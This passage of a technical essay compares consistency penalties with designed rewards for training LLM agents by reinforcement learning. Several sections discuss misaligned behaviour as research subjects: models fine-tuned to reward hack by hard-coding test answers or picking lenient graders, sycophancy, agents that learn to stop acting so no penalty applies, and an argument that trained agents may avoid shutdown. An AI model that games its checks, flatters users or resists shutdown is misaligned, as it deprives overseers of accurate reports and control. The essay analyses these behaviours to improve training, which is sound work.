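An agent can trivially avoid a consistency penalty, for example by never calling a tool, and can obey every rule against bad actions by never acting. Only the task term makes these policies score badly, and the constraint can outweigh that term if the constraint's weight λ is large enough.

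Suppose the weather agent calls the right tool with probability 0.9 under the old name and 0.6 under the new one. Its average success rate is 0.75 and the divergence is 0.311. An agent that calls the tool with probability 0.6 under both names succeeds less often but has no divergence, so its total is higher once λ exceeds about 0.48. Once λ exceeds 2.4, even an agent that never calls a tool has a higher total than the original. A stop-gradient on the old-name behaviour removes the penalty's direct push towards these solutions but can't rule them out.

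Tajdini and colleagues' own tests showed at most a small effect of this kind. On the implicit cost and latency tests, Qwen3.5-4B's missing tool calls increased by 1.3% of all items, and the model made the wrong number of calls on another 120 items. Calls to the more expensive or slower tool fell by 24.6 percentage points.

### Moving the penalty from the loss to the reward

To test Tajdini and colleagues' claim that agreement can't substitute for correct calls when the penalty is in the loss, compare two ways of training the weather agent. One adds λ KL(p ‖ q) to the loss. The other subtracts λ log( p(a)/q(a) ) from the reward for each sampled action a, treating the log-ratio as a fixed score. The two gradients are equal on average, as the earlier derivation showed, so both methods maximise

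expected task reward − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

The consistency penalty and the designed reward have the same best policy at every λ. At λ = 10, that policy calls the tool only 62% of the time. Putting the penalty in the loss doesn't stop a large weight from increasing agreement while making task performance worse.

This equivalence assumes that the developer uses the rewards unchanged, but GRPO normalises them, which makes the placement matter. The table shows the normalised reward, usually called the advantage, for a group of four rollouts. A correct call earns 1, and a rollout that disagrees with the reference behaviour loses λ.

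| Rollout | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.99 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, agrees | −0.99 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, disagrees | −1.01 | −1.41 | −1.34 |

At λ = 2, training reinforces the wrong call that agrees and discourages the correct call that disagrees. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the advantages are 1 for both correct calls and −1 for both wrong ones, whatever λ is. Tajdini and colleagues are right in the narrower sense that the task term never rewards a wrong call for agreeing, but the penalty's own gradient can still outweigh the task term's.

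Small weights cause a different problem when the penalty is in the reward. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and two of them disagree. The differences between their rewards are proportional to λ, and so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so λ cancels out. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. The same happens when all four are wrong. On any prompt that the agent always solves or always fails, a penalty in the reward therefore has the same effect however small λ is. A penalty in the loss is still scaled by λ on these prompts, although no task gradient opposes it.

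Normalisation also changes the balance between the penalty and the task on prompts that the agent sometimes solves. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the task gradient at a success rate of 50% and multiplies it by about 10 at 99%. A penalty in the loss isn't scaled up in this way, so its relative influence falls as the agent approaches perfect success.

Where the penalty is placed also affects noise. A penalty in the reward influences the policy only through sampled actions, so raising λ amplifies the sampling noise along with the signal.

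### Penalising an agent's actions

A single score for a whole rollout also penalises steps that were not at fault. If an agent takes twenty sensible steps and then deletes the wrong file, a lower total reward makes all twenty-one steps less likely. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead applies the penalty to the tokens of the offending action. A program checks each action against fixed rules and gives a penalty for a violation or a credit for meeting a requirement, such as verifying a customer's identity before making a change. The method normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward, then combines the two. On a set of simulated file-editing tasks, merging the same scores into one total doubled the number of episodes needed to reach the success threshold.

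Li and Shi propose four rules for such penalties:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can detect. Penalising a lack of progress teaches the agent to stop early, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and that it can't easily game the check.

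A few scripted demonstrations are supplied to satisfy the last rule. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before editing a protected file; otherwise, its edits silently failed. Every method based only on rewards ended with zero success because the agent never tried reading the access file. Adding one demonstration led to perfect success on held-out tasks.

The evidence for keeping an outcome reward comes from Li and Shi, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write formal mathematical proofs with five training signals, three runs each. When the only signal was a penalty for proof steps that produced errors, success fell to about zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress completely prevented this collapse in one run but not in the other two. No run collapsed under the three signals without a penalty. None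 of the five signals simply added a plain outcome reward to the penalty, so these runs do not show that doing so would be enough to prevent collapse.

A badly chosen rule can do the same damage. When Li and Shi trained an agent on an airline customer-service benchmark with generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, it learned within a few iterations not to make those calls. Rules based on the airline's procedures prevented this, but the agent still did no better on average than one trained on outcomes alone.

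The method worked better on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands. Harmful actions by Qwen3-4B fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Its success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both rates are too low to tell how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success.

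These results need independent replication. Li and Shi acknowledge that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and one figure lists the number of runs as both three and five. One of them works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes phone calls for its users.

### Adding a term or multiplying by it

Models trained by reinforcement learning often write longer and longer responses. A developer can subtract a penalty for length from the reward, but then a short wrong answer earns more than a long wrong one. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that with every penalty weight they tried, the model rapidly shortened its responses and its task reward suffered.

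Group normalisation probably explains part of this. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only in the added term, and normalisation cancels λ. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers, even if λ is tiny.

Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length:

reward = task reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

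With α = 0.33, a correct answer earns 0.86 at half the average length and 0.67 at 1.5 times the average length, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. If every answer in a group is wrong, the reward therefore doesn't favor shorter ones.

GR³ raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its average response from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% with an average of 11,079 tokens.

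However, multiplication doesn't remove the trade-off. In a smaller model, raising α from 0.33 to 1 lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 34.9%. Li and colleagues also show that when the task reward is either 0 or 1, multiplying is equivalent to adding a penalty only to correct answers. Restricting the penalty in this way protects the task, and multiplication extends that protection to rewards that vary continuously.

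Groups in which every answer is correct remain a problem, because normalisation then penalises the longer correct answers at full strength. Li and colleagues filter these groups out. They argue that when most answers in a group are correct, some correct ones must score below average however small α is. This is strictly true only when all the answers are correct, because with one wrong answer among sixteen, a small enough α leaves every correct answer above the average.

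A developer could multiply a task reward by a measure of agreement in the same way, so that an agent that consistently does nothing gets no reward. This would be a poor choice for serious harms, because an agent that fails its task and deletes a database would get the same zero as one that only fails. Li and Shi value penalties because an agent can still learn from them when every rollout in a group fails, while Li and colleagues see learning from such groups as a shortcut to avoid. The choice should depend on whether the constraint still matters when the task fails, as it does for deleting a database but usually doesn't for length.

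### The shape of the penalty

A penalty's value can be a poor guide to how hard it pushes the model. In the table, the push is the size of the penalty's gradient with respect to the logit for calling the tool, and the target probability of calling it is 0.9.

| Penalty | Value at p = 0.6 | Push at p = 0.6 | Value at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.22 | 0.07 |
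| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 3.82 | 0.89 |
| Half the squared difference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Like the Neutrality penalty, KL(p ‖ q) hardly corrects an agent whose choice is nearly certain. Raising λ to compensate for its weak push at p = 0.01 would make the penalty far too strong at p = 0.6. KL(q ‖ p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, but its push never exceeds 0.9.

The probability floor also affects the size of the penalty. With Tajdini and colleagues' floor of 10⁻¹² and weight of 0.005, an agent that always chose a degraded copy of a tool would incur a penalty of 0.14. Raising the floor would reduce that penalty without changing the penalty on tools that both interfaces share, so the floor acts as a second penalty weight that applies only to the copies.

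*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied penalty shapes in a related setting. Reinforcement learning often reuses rollouts from a slightly older policy, so developers limit how far the current policy moves from the older one. Many methods do this by limiting the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. A token that goes from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although only about 0.1% of the probability has moved, while a token that goes from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, although 19% has moved.

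They propose three criteria for a good penalty. It should set a stable boundary based on how much the distribution changes, keep the weight on each token's gradient bounded, and provide a smooth corrective signal when the policy moves away. Their method multiplies each token's policy gradient by

1 − (change in probability) / δ

when an update would move the policy further from the old one. The multiplier falls gradually to zero at the boundary δ and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the policy back. Across six training set-ups, the method matched or beat the accuracy of the alternatives, including several KL penalties.

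Yao and colleagues used δ = 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. If their code follows the published formula, the multiplier never drops below 0.92, so the corrective pull never happens. They may define δ differently in the code.

Their criteria apply to consistency penalties only by analogy, because a consistency penalty compares a policy's behavior on two inputs rather than two versions of the policy. Their advice to examine a divergence's gradient rather than its name still applies, as the table shows. Their penalty grows with the size of the advantage, which keeps the boundary independent of the reward scale. A consistency penalty scaled the same way would be zero whenever all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward, even if the agent was still inconsistent.

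### Stating a limit instead of a weight

Developers usually choose a fixed weight by trying several and comparing the results. Li and colleagues used a more explicit criterion for GR³, requiring that a correct answer of average length not score below its group's average. They tried several values of the weight, α, in a short run at the start of training and kept the largest that met the criterion at least 99.9% of the time. This gave 0.33 for mathematics but 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller, so a weight that suits one kind of reward can be unsuitable for another.

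Constrained optimisation goes further and adjusts the weight throughout training. The developer states a limit, for example that the average KL divergence between interfaces should be at most 0.05, and after each step updates the weight:

new λ = max( 0, λ + η × (measured divergence − limit) )

where η sets how quickly the weight adapts. If the agent has a divergence of 0.311 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.026 at that step. It keeps rising until the agent meets the limit, and falls again if the agent is more consistent than it needs to be. The weight in this role is a Lagrange multiplier. A limit is easier to justify than a weight, because it describes behaviour and doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward.

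Yao and colleagues describe two recent language-model methods that start from a limit on how far the policy can move during training. R²VPO (2026) uses a Lagrangian penalty on how much the probability ratios vary. TROLL (2025) has no weight to tune, but it must solve a small optimisation problem for every token to adjust the policy's output and keep that token within a KL limit. Neither method restricts how differently the policy behaves across inputs.

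An adaptive weight on consistency would need a reliable measurement of consistency. Otherwise, chance differences between small groups of rollouts would keep pushing λ up. If the limit is so strict that no competent policy can meet it, λ keeps growing until the agent settles on an incompetent policy that does, such as never calling a tool. A developer could guard against this by instead setting a minimum for task success and making the agent as consistent as possible while meeting that minimum.

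## What each approach guarantees

A limit on a consistency penalty is useful only if the developer knows what a given value means for the agent's behaviour. For penalties based on the KL divergence, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a worst case. If p and q are two distributions over the same actions, then for any action,

difference in probability ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 )

Suppose the weather agent's choices under the old and new tool names have a divergence of 0.02. Then no action's probability can differ by more than √(0.02/2) = 0.10 between the two names, and neither can the total probability of any set of actions. An evenly balanced choice can nearly reach this limit, since moving from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a divergence of 0.020. If the agent calls the tool with probability 0.9 under the old name, the same divergence allows a drop only to about 0.835.

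A difference of 0.10 in probability is small for a common action but large for one that should almost never happen. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a file in 0.1% of its decisions on the reference input. If q is its behaviour on that input and p is its behaviour on the perturbed input, a KL(p ‖ q) of 0.02 allows the deletion rate on the perturbed input to reach about 1.25%, and a KL(q ‖ p) of 0.02 allows it to reach 2.4%.

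### From one decision to a whole run

Divergences add up over a run. If an agent makes 50 decisions with an average divergence of 0.02 each, the total divergence is 1, and the probability of any outcome of the run can differ by at most √0.5, or about 0.71. At 100 decisions the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.10 over 50 decisions, the average divergence per decision would have to be no more than 0.0004.

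The inequality reflects a real risk here. At the deletion rates above, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in 50 independent decisions rises from 5% to 47%.

These figures hold only if the developer measures the penalty in the situations the agent will reach. When the perturbed behaviour is the first argument of the divergence, this means averaging the penalty over the agent's own runs on perturbed inputs. Tajdini and colleagues' rescoring term is instead computed on responses written under the reference interface. An agent working with renamed tools may meet error messages that never appear in those responses, and the term can't measure how the agent reacts to them.

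A weaker limit does hold for measurements on reference runs, because the difference over a run can't exceed the sum of the average differences at each decision. But fifty differences of 0.10 add up to 5, and the difference over a run can't exceed 1 anyway. For this limit to keep the whole run within 0.10, the average divergence per decision would have to be about 0.000008.

The penalty also has to cover everything the agent does. CIPR ignores a call's arguments, so it can't limit how often the agent asks for the wrong city's forecast. The tools must also respond the same way to matching calls. The divergence of 0.02 is usually an average, so it could come from a divergence of 2 at one decision in a hundred and zero at the rest. The limit of 0.10 then applies to the average difference but doesn't restrict what the agent does at the high-divergence decisions.

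Other penalties are harder to convert into guarantees. BCT's loss includes the entropy of the saved responses. A developer can estimate that entropy by scoring the responses with the frozen model on the reference prompts, then subtract it to estimate the divergence between whole responses. This divergence is often too large to be informative. For example, a divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 4 over a 200-token response. ACT's loss is a distance between activations, so a developer would also need to know how much the rest of the network can amplify a small difference. RMCT's penalty is the easiest of these to interpret. A value of 0.005 means that the rate of the chosen behaviour differs by 0.10, though other behaviours could differ by any amount.

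These limits don't apply to new kinds of input. If a tenth of the inputs in deployment are unlike anything the developer measured, the average difference could be as high as 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, because the difference on those new inputs could be as high as 1. This is a practical concern, because BCT failed when answers were planted in an earlier turn.

### Agreement with a bad reference

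An agent that agrees perfectly with the reference behaviour also repeats its mistakes. If the weather agent picks the wrong tool 30% of the time under the old name, and the difference is at most 0.10, it picks the wrong tool between 20% and 40% of the time under the new name. Consistency training can also change how often a model misbehaves overall, and Africa and Mani tested whether it raises or lowers that rate.

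The researchers fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each trained towards one of four kinds of misbehaviour. Some learned reward hacking from low-stakes examples, and could then hard-code the answers to tests or choose a lenient grader. Others learned to give risky financial advice and became harmful more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A third group learned a spurious correlation, judging restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance. A fourth group learned sycophancy from about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and then confirmed users' answers in general, whether or not they were right.

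Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. In five of them, the model generates its own training answers. For example, it may sample three answers and keep the one to which it assigns the highest probability, revise a draft, or keep an answer only if it agrees with one written in another format. The other two are BCT and ACT, though this version of BCT compares next-token distributions instead of training on a saved response.

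The table gives the percentage of runs in which misbehaviour fell. For ACT and BCT, each cell covers 20 runs, and the number in brackets is the mean change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points.

| Misbehaviour | Methods pooled | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
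| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. BCT's effect on sycophancy could be due to chance, but ACT's is unlikely to be. The paper gives different values for some averages in different places, so the directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier work used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the clean-prompt answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is plausible in general, but their example of a clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so it isn't obvious how the answer could be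 sycophantic. Something else may be contributing to the increase in sycophancy.

### When selecting answers makes things worse

Several of the methods generate a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect of this selection on misbehaviour depends on how η(s), the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned, changes with s. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as one sampled without selection, and generating more candidates never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

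For example, suppose that half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 50% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 30% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. The best of three answers is high-scoring with probability 7/8, so it is sycophantic 47.5% of the time. With eight answers, the rate is 49.9%.

A developer can estimate η before training. When Africa and Mani did so, the curves were mostly close to flat. In one case, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% across all levels of the score. Even if the rate rose steadily over that range, choosing the best of three answers would add only about 2 percentage points. Generating a single answer worked about as well as choosing from several. For reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, using a single answer reduced misbehaviour by 17 points with one method and 22 with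 another.

They also ran a control in which the model trained on one self-generated answer per prompt, with no scoring. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the full methods, so they think most of the reductions come from training on self-generated answers, which differ in style and content from the model's usual output. But the average reductions in the control were small, at 7.1 and 0.8 points. A recently added habit might also fade under many kinds of further fine-tuning.

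In a test on reward hacking, replacing some of the labels with answers from the instruction-tuned 8B model improved the results, but using answers from the stronger 70B version made the results worse.

Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4.2 points when the model kept its most probable answer and by 7.8 when it revised a draft. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection cause the increase. The evidence for this is weaker, because most of the score curves were nearly flat and revising a draft doesn't involve choosing among candidates. The control also can't explain the results for BCT and ACT, which train on paired prompts.

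The increase in sycophancy may matter less for ordinary chat models. It averaged 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but instruction-tuned versions showed almost no change. A more general warning sign was that the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The machine-learning conference ICML published the study in 2026 and lists it as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which describes these mixed results better than the title on the paper.

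### What a reward can guarantee

For some rewards, a developer can prove which policies earn the most. One example is DReST, which gives an agent less reward for a run length the more often the agent has recently chosen that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected total reward must be maximally Useful and maximally Neutral. Such a policy collects as much as possible for whichever length it chooses, and it chooses every available length with equal probability.

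The series needs more than one run because the first run's reward doesn't depend on its length. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't tell the runs apart, and that the developer knows which lengths are possible and the most the agent could collect for each one.

Training may not find the best policy, but here a policy that comes close still chooses between lengths fairly evenly. Suppose there are 32 runs, two lengths and b = 0.9, and a policy always collects the maximum for whichever length it chooses. If its total reward is within 1% of the best possible, it picks neither length more than about 58% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover new environments, where Cullen and colleagues' agents chose much less evenly.

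Thorstad points out that there is also no limit to the number of coins a Neutral agent can miss, because it splits its choices evenly between run lengths however much more the longer run offers. With two lengths, the agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, but with ten the loss can approach 90%.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent would accept shutdown. Thornley and colleagues base that claim on a separate, more speculative argument about how the agent would choose between different odds of stopping early or late.

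A developer can also test complete runs. If 300 independent runs contain no violations, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%, regardless of how many decisions each run contains. Pinsker's limit, by contrast, weakens as runs get longer. The test result holds only if the scorer detects every violation and the test runs resemble those in deployment. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs. The test works equally well for an agent trained with a penalty, if the developer can score its runs.

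### Many goals fit the same reward

High reward in training doesn't show what an agent will pursue in other situations. Thorstad discusses a version of this argument by Krakovna and Kramár (2023), who model the agent as having learned its own reward function. If this function leads to the best behaviour in every situation the agent met in training, training creates no pressure to change it, even if it differs from the developer's reward function in other situations.

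Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and continuing gives access to a state it can return to repeatedly. For any learned reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the values of being shut down and of the repeatable state gives a second function that fits the training equally well, because neither state appeared in training. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, continuing is better than shutting down under this second function.

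Every compatible reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that doesn't. Adding repeatable states adds more counterparts, so the share of compatible functions that favour shutdown can become as small as we like. If the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible function, it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. That assumption implies that experience doesn't influence behaviour in new situations, but trained models learn general features and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before.

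This objection seems right about the probabilities, but training still favours some generalisations over others, and they may not be the ones the developer wants. The weather agent, for example, relied on a familiar tool name. The argument is therefore a reason to test agents in new situations, but it doesn't show that resistance to shutdown is likely.

### When a small change in reward has a large effect

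The best policy can also change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that this depends on whether the best action is unique. The value of each action always changes gradually with the reward, and the best policy is stable as long as one action stays strictly best. But if two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best choice.

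Suppose the weather agent has two equally good forecast tools and uses each half the time. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.001 for using one of them, the best policy is to use that tool every time. With ten equally good tools used equally often, the same bonus would move 90% of the probability to the favored tool.

Ties in reward are common in language tasks because many different responses can earn the maximum reward. Xu uses this to explain why models ignore instructions about format or give invalid reasoning for correct answers. If the reward checks only the answer, responses with and without these faults earn the same. By the same result, a small additional reward can break the tie in favour of the response the developer wants.

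Xu's results concern exact optimal policies. In practice, a tiny reward difference usually has only a tiny effect on each training step, so the agent may never reach the new optimum. GRPO's normalisation can make that effect large when the rewards in a group differ only in the bonus.

Regularisation can make the best policy change more gradually. A KL penalty towards the starting model breaks ties in favour of the model's existing habits. Xu also proves a limit for entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied:

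largest change in any action's probability ≤ largest change in reward / ( 2α(1 − γ) )

where α is the weight on entropy and γ is the discount applied to future rewards at each step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, a reward change of 0.001 can shift a probability by at most 0.10. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.50, so the protection weakens for agents that plan further ahead. It also costs performance. In a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0.9, a policy with α = 0.1 picks the worse action 27% of the time.

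DReST avoids this kind of sudden change in another way. It lowers the reward each time the agent repeats a length, and this reduction soon outweighs a small bonus for choosing that length.

### Which of these objections apply to penalties

Penalties have the same problem with generalisation. An agent can be consistent on every training pair but not on other inputs, as Tajdini and colleagues' agent was when it learned to rely on a tool's position. Penalties can cover many more inputs, because the developer can compute them without knowing the right answer. But extra pairs don't expose an agent that makes the same mistake on both versions of an input.

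A consistency penalty of zero means perfect agreement on whatever the penalty compares, so the developer can see how far the agent still is from that target. With a designed reward, the highest achievable value is often unknown, which makes it harder to tell whether a theorem about optimal agents applies to the trained agent.

A penalty protects better against abrupt changes in behaviour when its reference is frozen than when its reference follows the current model. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions and the developer maximises the task reward minus λ times the divergence from a frozen reference. If λ is 0.02, changing one action's reward by 0.001 moves the optimal probability of choosing it by at most about 0.0125. If the reference instead follows the current model and two tools earn equal reward, a small change in reward can switch the agent's choice on the reference input. The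 penalty then pulls its choice on the perturbed input the same way, so the agent's behaviour changes abruptly even though it stays consistent across the two inputs.

| Property | What a penalty assures | What a reward assures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice at one decision | At KL 0.02, a difference of at most 0.10 on average | A measured difference, if the scorer compares both inputs | Test inputs resemble deployment |
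| Same behaviour over a run | At KL 0.02 per decision, at most 0.71 after 50 decisions and no limit from 100 | A violation rate below 1% after 300 clean runs, with 95% confidence | Penalty: measured on perturbed runs and covers every action. Reward: scorer detects every violation |
| Correct behaviour | About as correct as the reference, within the measured difference | Success on whatever the scorer checks | Sound reference or accurate scorer |
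| Even choice of run lengths | A limit on unevenness, if the developer can compute the length probabilities | Perfect evenness for the best DReST policy | DReST: indistinguishable runs, known lengths and maximum rewards |
| Good behaviour on new kinds of input | Nothing | Nothing | Needs separate tests |
| Gradual response to small reward changes | Yes, with a frozen reference and large enough λ | Yes, if one action is clearly best or with regularisation | Applies to exact best policies |
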